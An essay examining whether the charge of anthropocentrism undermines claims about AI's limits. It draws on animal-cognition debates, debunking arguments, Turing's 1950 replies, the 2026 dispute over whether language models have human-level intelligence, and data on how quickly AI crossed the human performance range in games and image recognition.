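# Anthropocentrism as an objection to claims about the limits of AI

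## What the charge of anthropocentrism says and what it could show

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), anthropocentrism is the habit of taking human minds as the standard for all minds. People mostly use the word as an accusation. One person says that AI cannot do something, or cannot pass some level, and another answers that the speaker has only described human beings.

Suppose a novelist says that no machine will ever write a great novel, because a great novelist has to draw on a life that includes a childhood and the death of a parent. A critic replies that this is how people come to write great novels, but that the novelist has given no reason to think it is the only way. The novelist has made a limit claim, which says that AI, or some kind of AI, cannot do a certain thing or cannot exceed a certain level. The critic has answered with the charge of anthropocentrism, the objection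 that a limit claim rests on taking human minds, or what humans can picture, as the standard for all minds.

Exchanges like this are about as old as the computer, and the British mathematician Alan Turing was already answering claims about machines' limits in 1950. The dispute matters because, if AI has firm limits not far above human ability, nobody needs to plan for superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. But if people believe in those limits only because they cannot picture a machine exceeding them, their belief is very little reason not to plan.

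Anthropomorphism, a different mistake from anthropocentrism, is attributing human traits to something non-human without sufficient evidence, as when someone takes a chatbot's apology for remorse. A person can make both mistakes at once by picturing an AI as a clerk who has ambitions and gets tired, which gives it both human traits and human limits.

In environmental ethics, "anthropocentrism" also commonly means the moral view that only human beings matter for their own sake. The novelist could reject that view, believing that cows have moral claims and that machines might one day have them, and still be sure that no machine will write well. Anthropic reasoning shares the Greek root but is a different idea. It corrects for the fact that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist, so we should not be surprised that we live on a habitable planet.

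### The quarrel over animal minds

Psychologists who study animals were arguing about these mistakes long before AI existed. Conwy Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of their field, wanted to stop his colleagues from reading human thoughts into animals. In 1894 he proposed a rule, now called Morgan's Canon, that psychologists should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. For example, a dog that lifts the latch of a gate may understand how the latch works, or it may have hit on the right movement by accident and repeated it.

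People still disagree about what Morgan's Canon means. Many take it as a general preference for simple explanations, but *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* rejects this reading as a misrepresentation dating from the 1890s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another reading, in which the Canon guards against anthropomorphism by requiring researchers to show that basic mechanisms cannot account for a behaviour before they credit the animal with anything more humanlike. Morgan himself was quite willing to be impressed by animals, and *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) recounts how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble held in her mandibles to hammer down the earth over her burrow.

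Morgan's rule does not stop a researcher from crediting an animal with too little. The primatologist Frans de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, coined the word "anthropodenial" for this mistake. It means a refusal to see what is humanlike in other animals, or animal-like in people. One of his cases is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Chicago's Brookfield Zoo. When a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into the primate exhibit, she scooped him up, cradled him and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists attributed this to a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and had taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal pointed out that nobody raises such doubts about a person who saves an injured dog, whatever the person's upbringing. He also used the appeal to simplicity to support his own view. The evolutionary distance between humans and apes is small,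 so if the two behave alike, the simpler assumption is that similar mental processes lie behind the behaviour.

In *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner divided the mistake into more specific kinds. Researchers may choose tasks at which humans happen to excel, or they may find an animal interesting only to the extent that it behaves like a person. Buckner worried most about what he calls semantic anthropocentrism, which is defining a vague psychological word so strictly that nothing less than human-level ability satisfies it. He compares the word "bald", whose threshold shifts depending on whether one has just thought of Patrick Stewart or Cher.

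Buckner's main example is "theory of mind", roughly the ability to represent what others perceive, want or believe. Both sides agree that chimpanzees have some success in responding to what other chimpanzees perceive when they are competing, but largely fail when they have to cooperate. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli say that this is not real theory of mind, which works across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on that ability in most of their everyday interactions. Buckner calls setting this kind of standard "anthropofabulation", which combines anthropocentrism with confabulation about how clever people usually are. His remedy comes from David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation common to humans and animals must apply to both. In 2021 Buckner extended the diagnosis to artificial neural networks, where similar biases can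 distort the tests that people set.

None of this justifies the opposite presumption. De Waal wanted researchers who suspected that chimpanzees deceive one another to derive predictions from that suspicion and test them. Buckner quotes the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who wrote in 2005 that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism." An experimenter who can devise a task on which the rival explanations predict different results does not need a presumption for or against animal minds.

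Some of the original support for the charge doesn't carry over to AI. De Waal's argument from simplicity depends on kinship, and a language model shares no ancestors with anyone. Morgan's case for his Canon also depended on biology. According to Clatterbuck and Sober, Morgan assumed that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and believed that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Neither assumption helps much in judging a machine, since engineers can build a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else.

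People who deny minds to apes exaggerate how far apes differ from humans, whereas the novelist, if she is wrong, has exaggerated how similar machines are to humans. She has assumed that a machine must need a life in order to write because people do.

### The charge as an argument

Set out in full, the critic's reply to the novelist runs as follows:

1. She came to believe in the limit by generalising from human beings.
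2. Generalising from human beings is an unreliable way to form beliefs about non-human minds.
3. Nothing else supports her belief.

Therefore her belief in the limit is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that uses the origin of a belief to take away its justification. In Guy Kahane's version (*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, 2011), the two premises are that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Kahane needs no separate premise about other support for the belief, because his first premise requires an explanation that rules out any contribution from a truth-tracking process. Stating that requirement as a separate premise makes it harder to forget.

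The conclusion is about the novelist's belief, and nothing about machines follows from it. John Pollock explains why in *Defeasible Reasoning* with an example. Someone has seen a number of swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, whom everyone regards as reliable, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. An incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident, so the warning is not a reason to think Herbert's statement false. It only removes the reason to believe the statement on Herbert's word. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater.

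The critic is in Simon's position. If the charge succeeds, the novelist loses her reason for believing in the limit, but the limit may still exist. To rebut her claim, the critic would need something else, such as a great novel by a machine or a good argument that one is possible.

Undercutting can also be reversed. In Pollock's story, Herbert gave a reason to doubt the original belief about white swans, and Simon's warning restores that belief. Likewise, if the critic turns out to be mistaken about how the novelist came by her belief, her reasons support it as well as they did before the charge of anthropocentrism.

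Kahane warns against concluding that there is no limit just because someone has no good reason to think there is one. Showing that a belief is unjustified does not justify believing the opposite. At most it improves the opposite's relative standing. He adds that there may be debunking explanations for both sides of a dispute. Someone may be confident that superintelligence is possible because they have pictured a very clever person and then imagined more of the same, which is also generalising from humans. If the charge undermines the novelist's belief, it undermines this person's too, and both should withhold judgement until there is better evidence.

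### How well the premises hold up

The premise about where the belief came from is a claim about psychology or history, so it needs evidence. Kahane thinks that debunkers tend to be careless about this. He calls the matching premise in evolutionary arguments an extremely ambitious empirical claim, and he regards the historical explanations that Nietzsche and Peter Singer offered for moral beliefs as sketchy speculation at best. It is also not enough to show that human beings figure somewhere in the belief's history. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which casts no doubt on relativity. Similarly, if the novelist began by thinking about her own childhood but then read two hundred machine-written novels and found them all dull, her belief would now rest on evidence about machines.

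Some claims about AI's limits include a human standard in their wording, and then the history hardly matters. Someone who says that AI does not "really" understand anything, and who counts only what humans manage at their best as understanding, has made the mistake of definition that Buckner describes. The remedy is to ask what a system would have to do to qualify, and whether most people would.

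Whether generalising from humans is unreliable depends on what the generalisation is about. Kahane's plainest example of a hopeless method is flipping a coin to decide what to believe, because the coin would land the same way whether the belief was true or false. Some claims about the limits of AI look similarly unreliable. People find it hard to picture how a machine could write a great novel, but they might well find it just as hard if machines could write one. Humans are also only one species with one kind of brain, which is a narrow sample from which to draw conclusions about every possible mind.

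The same sample can show that something is possible. One human being who can do a thing is enough to establish that a physical system can do it, at least for anyone who takes human beings to be physical systems. Much less follows from the fact that no human being can do something, because the obstacle may be peculiar to humans.

But the obstacle may not be specific to humans. Nobody can read a letter that burned to ash before anyone copied it, and a machine could not either, because the information is missing. Today's language models also learn largely from text that people wrote, which is some reason to expect human patterns in what they do, but a poor reason to expect them to have the same limits as humans. The critic therefore needs to explain why the particular obstacle affects humans but would not affect a machine.

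De Waal notes that a grinning rhesus monkey looks delighted to a newcomer, while primatologists who have spent many hours watching the species know that it bares its teeth when intimidated. He still thinks people can use themselves as a guide to monkeys, as long as they check the ideas this suggests against what they know of the animal. Claims about the limits of AI that start from human beings can be checked in the same way, and some will hold up.

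A critic who claims that human experience is no guide at all to other minds goes too far. That claim rejects a good part of what people use to predict AI, including part of the case for predicting that AI will do well. Kahane describes a similar problem for philosophers who use evolution to debunk selected moral intuitions. He argues that they cannot easily confine the debunking to those intuitions, since a parallel argument threatens all evaluative beliefs, including the ones they wanted to keep.

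### Causes and reasons

An older objection to this whole way of arguing is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who suffered from *hidradenitis suppurativa*, an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some have suggested that the disease was the source of Marx's views on alienation. Even if it was, finding a fault in those views would still require examining the reasons Marx gave for them.

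C. S. Lewis made the complaint more sharply in the 1940s. He called the vice Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he said so because he was a man. A Bulverist assumes that the opponent is wrong and then explains how he became so silly. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, Lewis insisted that one must first show that the argument fails and only then, if one likes, look for the psychological causes of the error. He compared this to checking a sum, where the only way to find out whether it is right is to do the arithmetic.

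Lewis did not deny that beliefs have causes. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him as treating a reason as a special kind of cause, and as accusing Bulverists of claiming reasons for their own beliefs while attributing everyone else's to mere causes. "You only say that because you are human" has the same form as Mrs Bulver's reply and does just as little to refute a theorem about triangles.

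Even so, learning why one believes something can be a good reason to stop believing it. The philosopher Roger White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with a case where it plainly is not. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a ground for it, so pointing to the cause does not undermine the belief. The coin-flipper is in a worse position, and so is Kahane's doting mother, who would admire her son's conduct whether he did one thing or the opposite. Once people see that they formed a belief in such a way, they can no longer reasonably hold it on that basis. Kahane therefore accepts the general form of the debunking argument, although he thinks its popular use in ethics fails.

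Whether a debunking is fair or is Bulverism nearly always depends on whether the person has some other reason for the belief. In Pollock's theory, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, so a critic who defeats one argument and leaves another untouched has not shown that anyone should give up the conclusion. Suppose the novelist adds that a program which learns by predicting existing novels can only produce more of the same. This argument doesn't depend on childhoods or dead parents, so the charge of anthropocentrism doesn't weaken it. It may still be a bad argument, and a critic might answer that many good novels came about by recombining old material.

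It makes no difference that the novelist thought of the argument late. Kahane observes that a bad starting point can lead a person to look for good reasons, and if those reasons now sustain the belief, it is justified. But some people's later reasons are products of their original bias. Kahane would say that their belief remains unjustified even if the reasons happen to be good, because whether a person *is* justified is a separate question from whether the belief *could* be justified. That distinction matters for assessing the novelist, but someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do should care whether the reasons are good, whoever holds them and for whatever motive.

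This makes the charge of anthropocentrism harder to support than it looks. To show that nothing else supports the belief, a critic has to find the fault in each of the other arguments for it, and after doing that the critic has little further need of the charge.

The remark still has some force against claims that rest on intuition alone, which are the beliefs for which Kahane thinks debunking matters most. Some claims about AI's limits are like this, because the speaker simply finds it obvious that no machine could do the thing. The fact that many others agree doesn't help such a speaker much. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on attitudes that have an evolutionary explanation. If we would all have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. People who can't imagine a machine writing a novel all have much the same human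 capacity for imagining things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of as many independent witnesses.

Someone who thinks a limit on AI is obvious because they can't picture how a machine could do something is mistaking a failure of imagination for evidence that no machine can do it. The charge of anthropocentrism is usually fair against such a person. A principled limit, by contrast, is derived from stated premises about logic, computation, physics or information, and it holds for every system that satisfies them. Calling such a limit anthropocentric does nothing to refute it, because a valid derivation from those premises holds whatever species produced it. The critic has to find a false premise or a bad step, or show that the AI in question does not satisfy the premises. In 1950, Turing had to answer both objectors who relied on obviousness and objectors who claimed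 a principled limit.

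## Turing's objectors in 1950 and the 2026 claim that general intelligence has arrived

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then answered the objections he expected. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to the paper by Jack Copeland, said Turing wrote it more as propaganda than as deep philosophy, and some of the replies are accordingly brisk.

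### Wishful thinking and bad induction

According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given only to human beings. Turing rejected the premise but replied in theological terms. He argued that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a brain able to use it, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do by having children.

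Turing brought in motives only after that, which is the order C. S. Lewis demanded. Under the heading "heads in the sand" he described people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful. He thought that most people feel this a little and that intellectuals feel it most, since they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He also thought this feeling helped explain the theological argument's popularity. He thought the hope called for consolation more than refutation, and suggested looking for consolation in the transmigration of souls.

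Most claims about AI's limits today would fall under another of Turing's headings, the "arguments from various disabilities". People who make these arguments grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He wrote that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he believed they had reached them by "scientific induction", generalising from the machines they had seen. A man who has seen thousands of ugly machines, each built for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, concludes that machines are necessarily like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, quotes a similar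 remark from 1948, in which Turing blamed the very limited machinery in use before about 1940 for the belief that machines could only ever do simple, repetitive jobs.

Turing argued that people had been misled by a bad sample of machines, most of which had very little storage. Strictly speaking, this is not a charge of anthropocentrism, because somebody could make the mistake without holding any opinion about human beings. It is also more useful than a charge of vanity, which can be made against anybody who claims a limit and gives nobody anything to check. The Manchester computer of his day could hold about 165,000 binary digits, and his forecast was about machines with around a billion, some six thousand times as many. He thought that complaining about a machine's lack of varied behaviour amounted to complaining about its lack of storage. He would have been wrong if storage had grown and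 machines had still done only one thing each.

Still, Turing offered no evidence that his objectors had reasoned in this way, and he admitted that the induction would be largely unconscious. Kahane's complaint about careless debunkers applies to him too. Even if he was right about them, he had only undercut their belief. For a positive case he relied on a mathematical result. With enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so the behaviour of existing computers under their existing programs was a poor guide to what one might do under another. (He dealt separately with an objection from Gödel's theorem, which no remark about induction could have answered.)

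The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had a different objection. In 1949 he said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that examiners find out whether a student really understands something by asking questions about it. He didn't accuse Jefferson of vanity or bad induction. He also noted that many claims that machines could never do certain things were really Jefferson's objection. If someone explained how a machine could do the thing in question, listeners were unimpressed, because they felt that any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

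### The case that the machines have arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment that combines Turing's demand for a consistent standard with an explicit charge of bias. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answer yes for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They call the conclusion straightforward once one clears up some confusions, compares fairly and avoids "anthropocentric biases", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

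They begin from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They refine this into breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They use clear cases to judge how much of each is enough. Humans have general intelligence (they set aside the view that even humans lack it), and a pocket calculator does not. They draw no sharp line between these cases, and they do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either.

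We infer that other people understand things from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to use the same method for machines. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. If a person solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, law and programming, we would explain it by their intelligence, so we should explain a model's success at the same problems in the same way.

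According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people have ever made. The comment concludes that the leading models had already reached the expert level.

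The best-known figure for the lowest tier comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. This is Benjamin Bergen, a colleague of the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the comment. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play a humanlike character, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that without those instructions GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Even 36% is better than Turing forecast, because interrogators were right only 64% of the time.

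The same experiment also gives a good reason not to rely on the test. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, did so 21% of the time. A test on which those two score about the same is not measuring general ability. Benjamin Bergen himself says that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Turing had worried that his game would be unfair to a machine that thought in its own way, but the human standard helped GPT-4.5. The comment's case therefore has to rest mainly on the expert tier.

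### What the charge of bias adds

Chen and colleagues reply to a long list of objections, and they openly describe the claim that intelligence needs a body as biased. They say people seem to apply this requirement only to AI. Most of us would consider a brain in a vat intelligent, or an alien that communicated by radio, and Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

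In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner called the charge of anthropocentrism unfair. As far as he knew, no serious expert thinks that intelligence requires a *human* body, and many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. He said the paper needed to answer the view that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking had a body and received plenty of such feedback. Daniel Story added that the paper's own definition refers to tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving about, and that this weakens the paper's complaint about others taking humans as the standard.

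The examples of the alien and the brain in the vat suggest that what most people mean by intelligence does not include having a body, and this argument does not rely on accusing anyone of bias. Whether a system can learn enough about the physical world without acting in it has to be tested by experiment. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, described an informal test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked current models to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. They drew a decent possum but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed their lack of experience of the world. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, suspected that developers had added the visual components to finished language models, and expected the fault to disappear within one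 to three years. If he is right, better training will fix the fault without giving the models a body, and the sceptic has made the mistake Turing described of assuming that a defect in the machines he has seen must be present in all machines.

The charge of bias is even less relevant to the dispute over agency. Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task, but argue that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it only answered questions. A commenter at Leiter Reports objected that coping with new situations includes working out what is worth doing, and that the Greeks believed the oracle had divine purposes of its own. Another answered that companies discourage models from developing their own goals because they want predictable products, and that researchers have already experimented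 with agents that set goals for themselves. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "intelligent" and partly about what engineers can build, and neither question depends on whether anyone has overrated human beings.

Models also hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as facts. The authors reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that making things up is enough to disqualify a mind. But Elisa Freschi objected that models make quite different mistakes from people, and another commenter observed that a professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under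 identical conditions. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict anyway. Repeating the experiment would show whether newer models still do this.

Finally, children learn concepts from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They do play equally well, but most people would suspect that the quicker one had more talent. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a theory on a similar idea. In the summary given by *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), benchmark scores measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. One could compare how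 efficiently two machines learn without referring to humans, so the charge of anthropocentrism does not apply to this standard.

### Whether people and models are comparable

Vannacci (2026), in a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, argues that inferring intelligence from behaviour assumes a "fictitious" symmetry between people and language models. When we credit people with intelligence, he says, we have no other explanation of what they do. We do have another explanation of what a language model does, because engineers built it and know its operating principle, the statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In his view, establishing general intelligence would require evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for the model's behaviour. In a longer statement in Italian, Vannacci adds that a model's complexity makes its outputs hard to trace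 but does not make it mysterious.

It is hard to see what could meet Vannacci's condition. Everything a computer does comes from its mechanism, and presumably the same is true of a brain. A complete account of the brain's mechanism would not make people any less intelligent. Vannacci also relies too heavily on the phrase "prediction of the next token". It describes what developers trained the model to do but doesn't explain how the model solves an equation, just as natural selection explains what shaped the brain but not how a person solves one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism but not as a complete account. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, had already argued that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to give further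 justification. Without it, their objection resembles that of the listeners who told Turing that a mechanical method must be base.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better case for treating humans and machines differently. At Daily Nous he began with a look-up table, an imaginary list containing a suitable reply to anything one could type. Its behaviour would be faultless, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist only of behaviour. He then responded to the charge of bias. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would be foolish to keep relying on a glance after learning that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Similarly, it is relevant evidence whether an answer came from an unaided human brain or from a system that engineers built to produce such answers.

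Maudlin is right that taking this into account is not a bias, but how much it should count is less clear. His table would be larger than the visible universe, so language models must be doing something else, and the example shows only that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. When he then describes language models as unintelligent systems with mostly good outputs, he assumes the point in dispute. His criterion is whether a system produces its answers in ways appropriately similar to ours, which researchers can investigate. A commenter at Leiter Reports listed work that traces the computations inside networks, including evidence for and against the idea that models represent the world systematically. How similar the process must be to ours is a further question, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) consider it anthropocentric bias to rule out genuine competence that differs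 substantially from our own.

### Moving the goalposts

An older complaint among many defenders of AI is that sceptics name a test, machines pass it, and the sceptics then name a harder one. The title of the blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) sums up this complaint. Chen and colleagues call objections that keep shifting in this way "dogmatic".

To support the complaint that sceptics move the goalposts, one has to show that the same people changed their tests. If one sceptic said that chess required intelligence and another now says that novels do, neither has changed position. Even a person who does change tests may have learned that the old one was poor, for example by seeing ELIZA do about as well on it as GPT-4o. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, argues that it makes no sense in science to fix a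 single benchmark for an empirical question permanently, because new theories require more sensitive tests.

It matters more whether the sceptic concedes anything when machines pass a test. In the discussion at Leiter Reports, Franz-Peter Griesmaier cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions written because models already scored above 90% on popular tests. He gave scores ranging from 2% to 14%, and models released since then have scored considerably higher. Griesmaier left it to others to draw conclusions about human-level intelligence, but a sceptic who based a case on the low scores should now revise it, and would be dogmatic to cite another exam without acknowledging the improvement on this one.

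Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the people who now accept strong benchmark scores as proof of artificial general intelligence are the ones who moved the goalposts, because the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments. This is only partly fair to the *Nature* comment. Its definition, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", is demanding, but olympiads and examinations test only a small part of what it covers.

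Their own view is open to refutation, so it is wrong to call it "dogmatic". They hold that language models approximate the statistical patterns of human output without the flexible competence behind it. In early 2026 they listed what they saw as the consequences, including poor long-horizon reasoning and a heavy dependence on people to set up and correct the work. They also discounted AI proofs of some open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős as rapid recombination of known techniques. Much of this has dated quickly, since AI systems now carry out far longer tasks and have solved problems that are far more famous. Those results count against the theory, and they can do so only because its proponents made specific claims. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends a related position, that general intelligence has structural requirements which current benchmarks do not assess.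 That position is reasonable as long as its defenders can describe a test that would assess those requirements.

Edward Feser has never retreated from his position, because it never depended on a test. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, takes intelligence to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. They therefore simulate intelligence as the conjurors Penn and Teller simulate magic, and making the simulation more convincing does not make it real. He presents this as a conceptual point about how the machines work, not as a rival explanation of the evidence. An opponent therefore has to dispute his premises, as one of his readers did by asking how human beings get from physical signals to meanings.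 Another reader asked whether there was any specific behaviour that Feser thought computers would never manage. If there is none, his argument may be sound but give no basis for predicting what AI will be able to do.

Turing suggested a different sign of dogmatism when he remarked that believers in the theological and "heads in the sand" objections would probably not be interested in any criteria. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter does not show this sign, because he makes a specific, testable claim. He says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, which often leave out judges' political and economic reasons. His objection rests on missing information rather than on a failure to imagine clever machines. It may still be wrong, because some of that information is available in text. Legal scholars have written a good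 deal about judges' unstated reasons, and judges' votes are on record. One test would be to ask models to predict how particular judges will vote in pending cases.

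## Whether "far smarter than a human" means anything

Chen and colleagues argued that machines have already reached the human level. People who worry about superintelligence also assume that intelligence can go far beyond that level. Some critics doubt this, and others say that "far smarter than a human" doesn't mean anything. Each side has accused the other of treating humans as the standard for all minds.

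### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, often drew a line in his lectures with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he calls this everyday view of intelligence "parochial", because we deal socially only with other humans and so the differences between them look large to us. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left-hand end, and the line extends far to the right.

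He puts the two men so close together mainly because of their anatomy. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's brain had at most a few minor improvements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He grants that the gap between a dumb and a clever person may look large "from an anthropocentric perspective", but says that on a less parochial view they have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

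The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to having read about a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, when he was twelve. He admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence. The admission is significant because Hofstadter may have been generalising from real people, while Yudkowsky based the right-hand end of his scale on characters from novels.

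When the essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter guessed that Hofstadter saw a bigger gap between the idiot and Einstein than between the idiot and a chimpanzee. Another thought that Yudkowsky had understated his point, because a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But if a list of shared parts puts the mouse next to Einstein, it is a poor guide to how much two minds differ in ability.

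Evolution provides a better argument that something could be smarter than Einstein. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, which doesn't require the best possible brain. Yudkowsky says that humans evolved to hunt deer and then to argue that they deserved a larger share of the meat. He compares Einstein's doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) lists some of the constraints on the human brain: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the adult has to carry the brain around, and the body can supply it with only so much energy. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but that ours are already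 close to the size at which they start to misfire at random.

Anyone who accuses others of anthropocentrism ought to explain why an obstacle affects humans but would not affect a machine. In this case, human brain size is limited because a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis, and a data centre has no such constraint. This removes one reason for thinking that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, but it doesn't show how far away that limit is, because machines have physical limits of their own.

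### How long machines took to cross the human range

Many people also took the diagram as a forecast, reasoning that if the idiot and Einstein are so close, an AI that reaches one should pass the other almost at once. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander imagines a machine that matches an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He found the argument very convincing until he saw the data on particular tasks.

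Much of that data comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range looks large compared with the space below it. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that in fields such as programming and theoretical physics, the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The width of the range matters for planning because it affects how long people would have between the arrival of economically useful AI and dangerous AI.

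AI Impacts has also estimated how long machines took to cross the range:

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | superhuman | about 50 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | about 38 |
| Go | beginner | superhuman | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

The diagram compares two gaps, so the fairest test is to compare these times with the time machines took to reach the bottom of the human range. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They therefore took at most 19 years to reach the weakest players and then more than 30 to pass the strongest. In draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human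 range in English draughts*, the first stage took perhaps four years and the second took 38. Both games contradict the diagram, but image recognition supports it. Programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

These numbers depend heavily on where one starts counting. Alexander once offered Go as evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because programs took only six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol. The rise to that level took three decades if one counts from when programs played like beginners.

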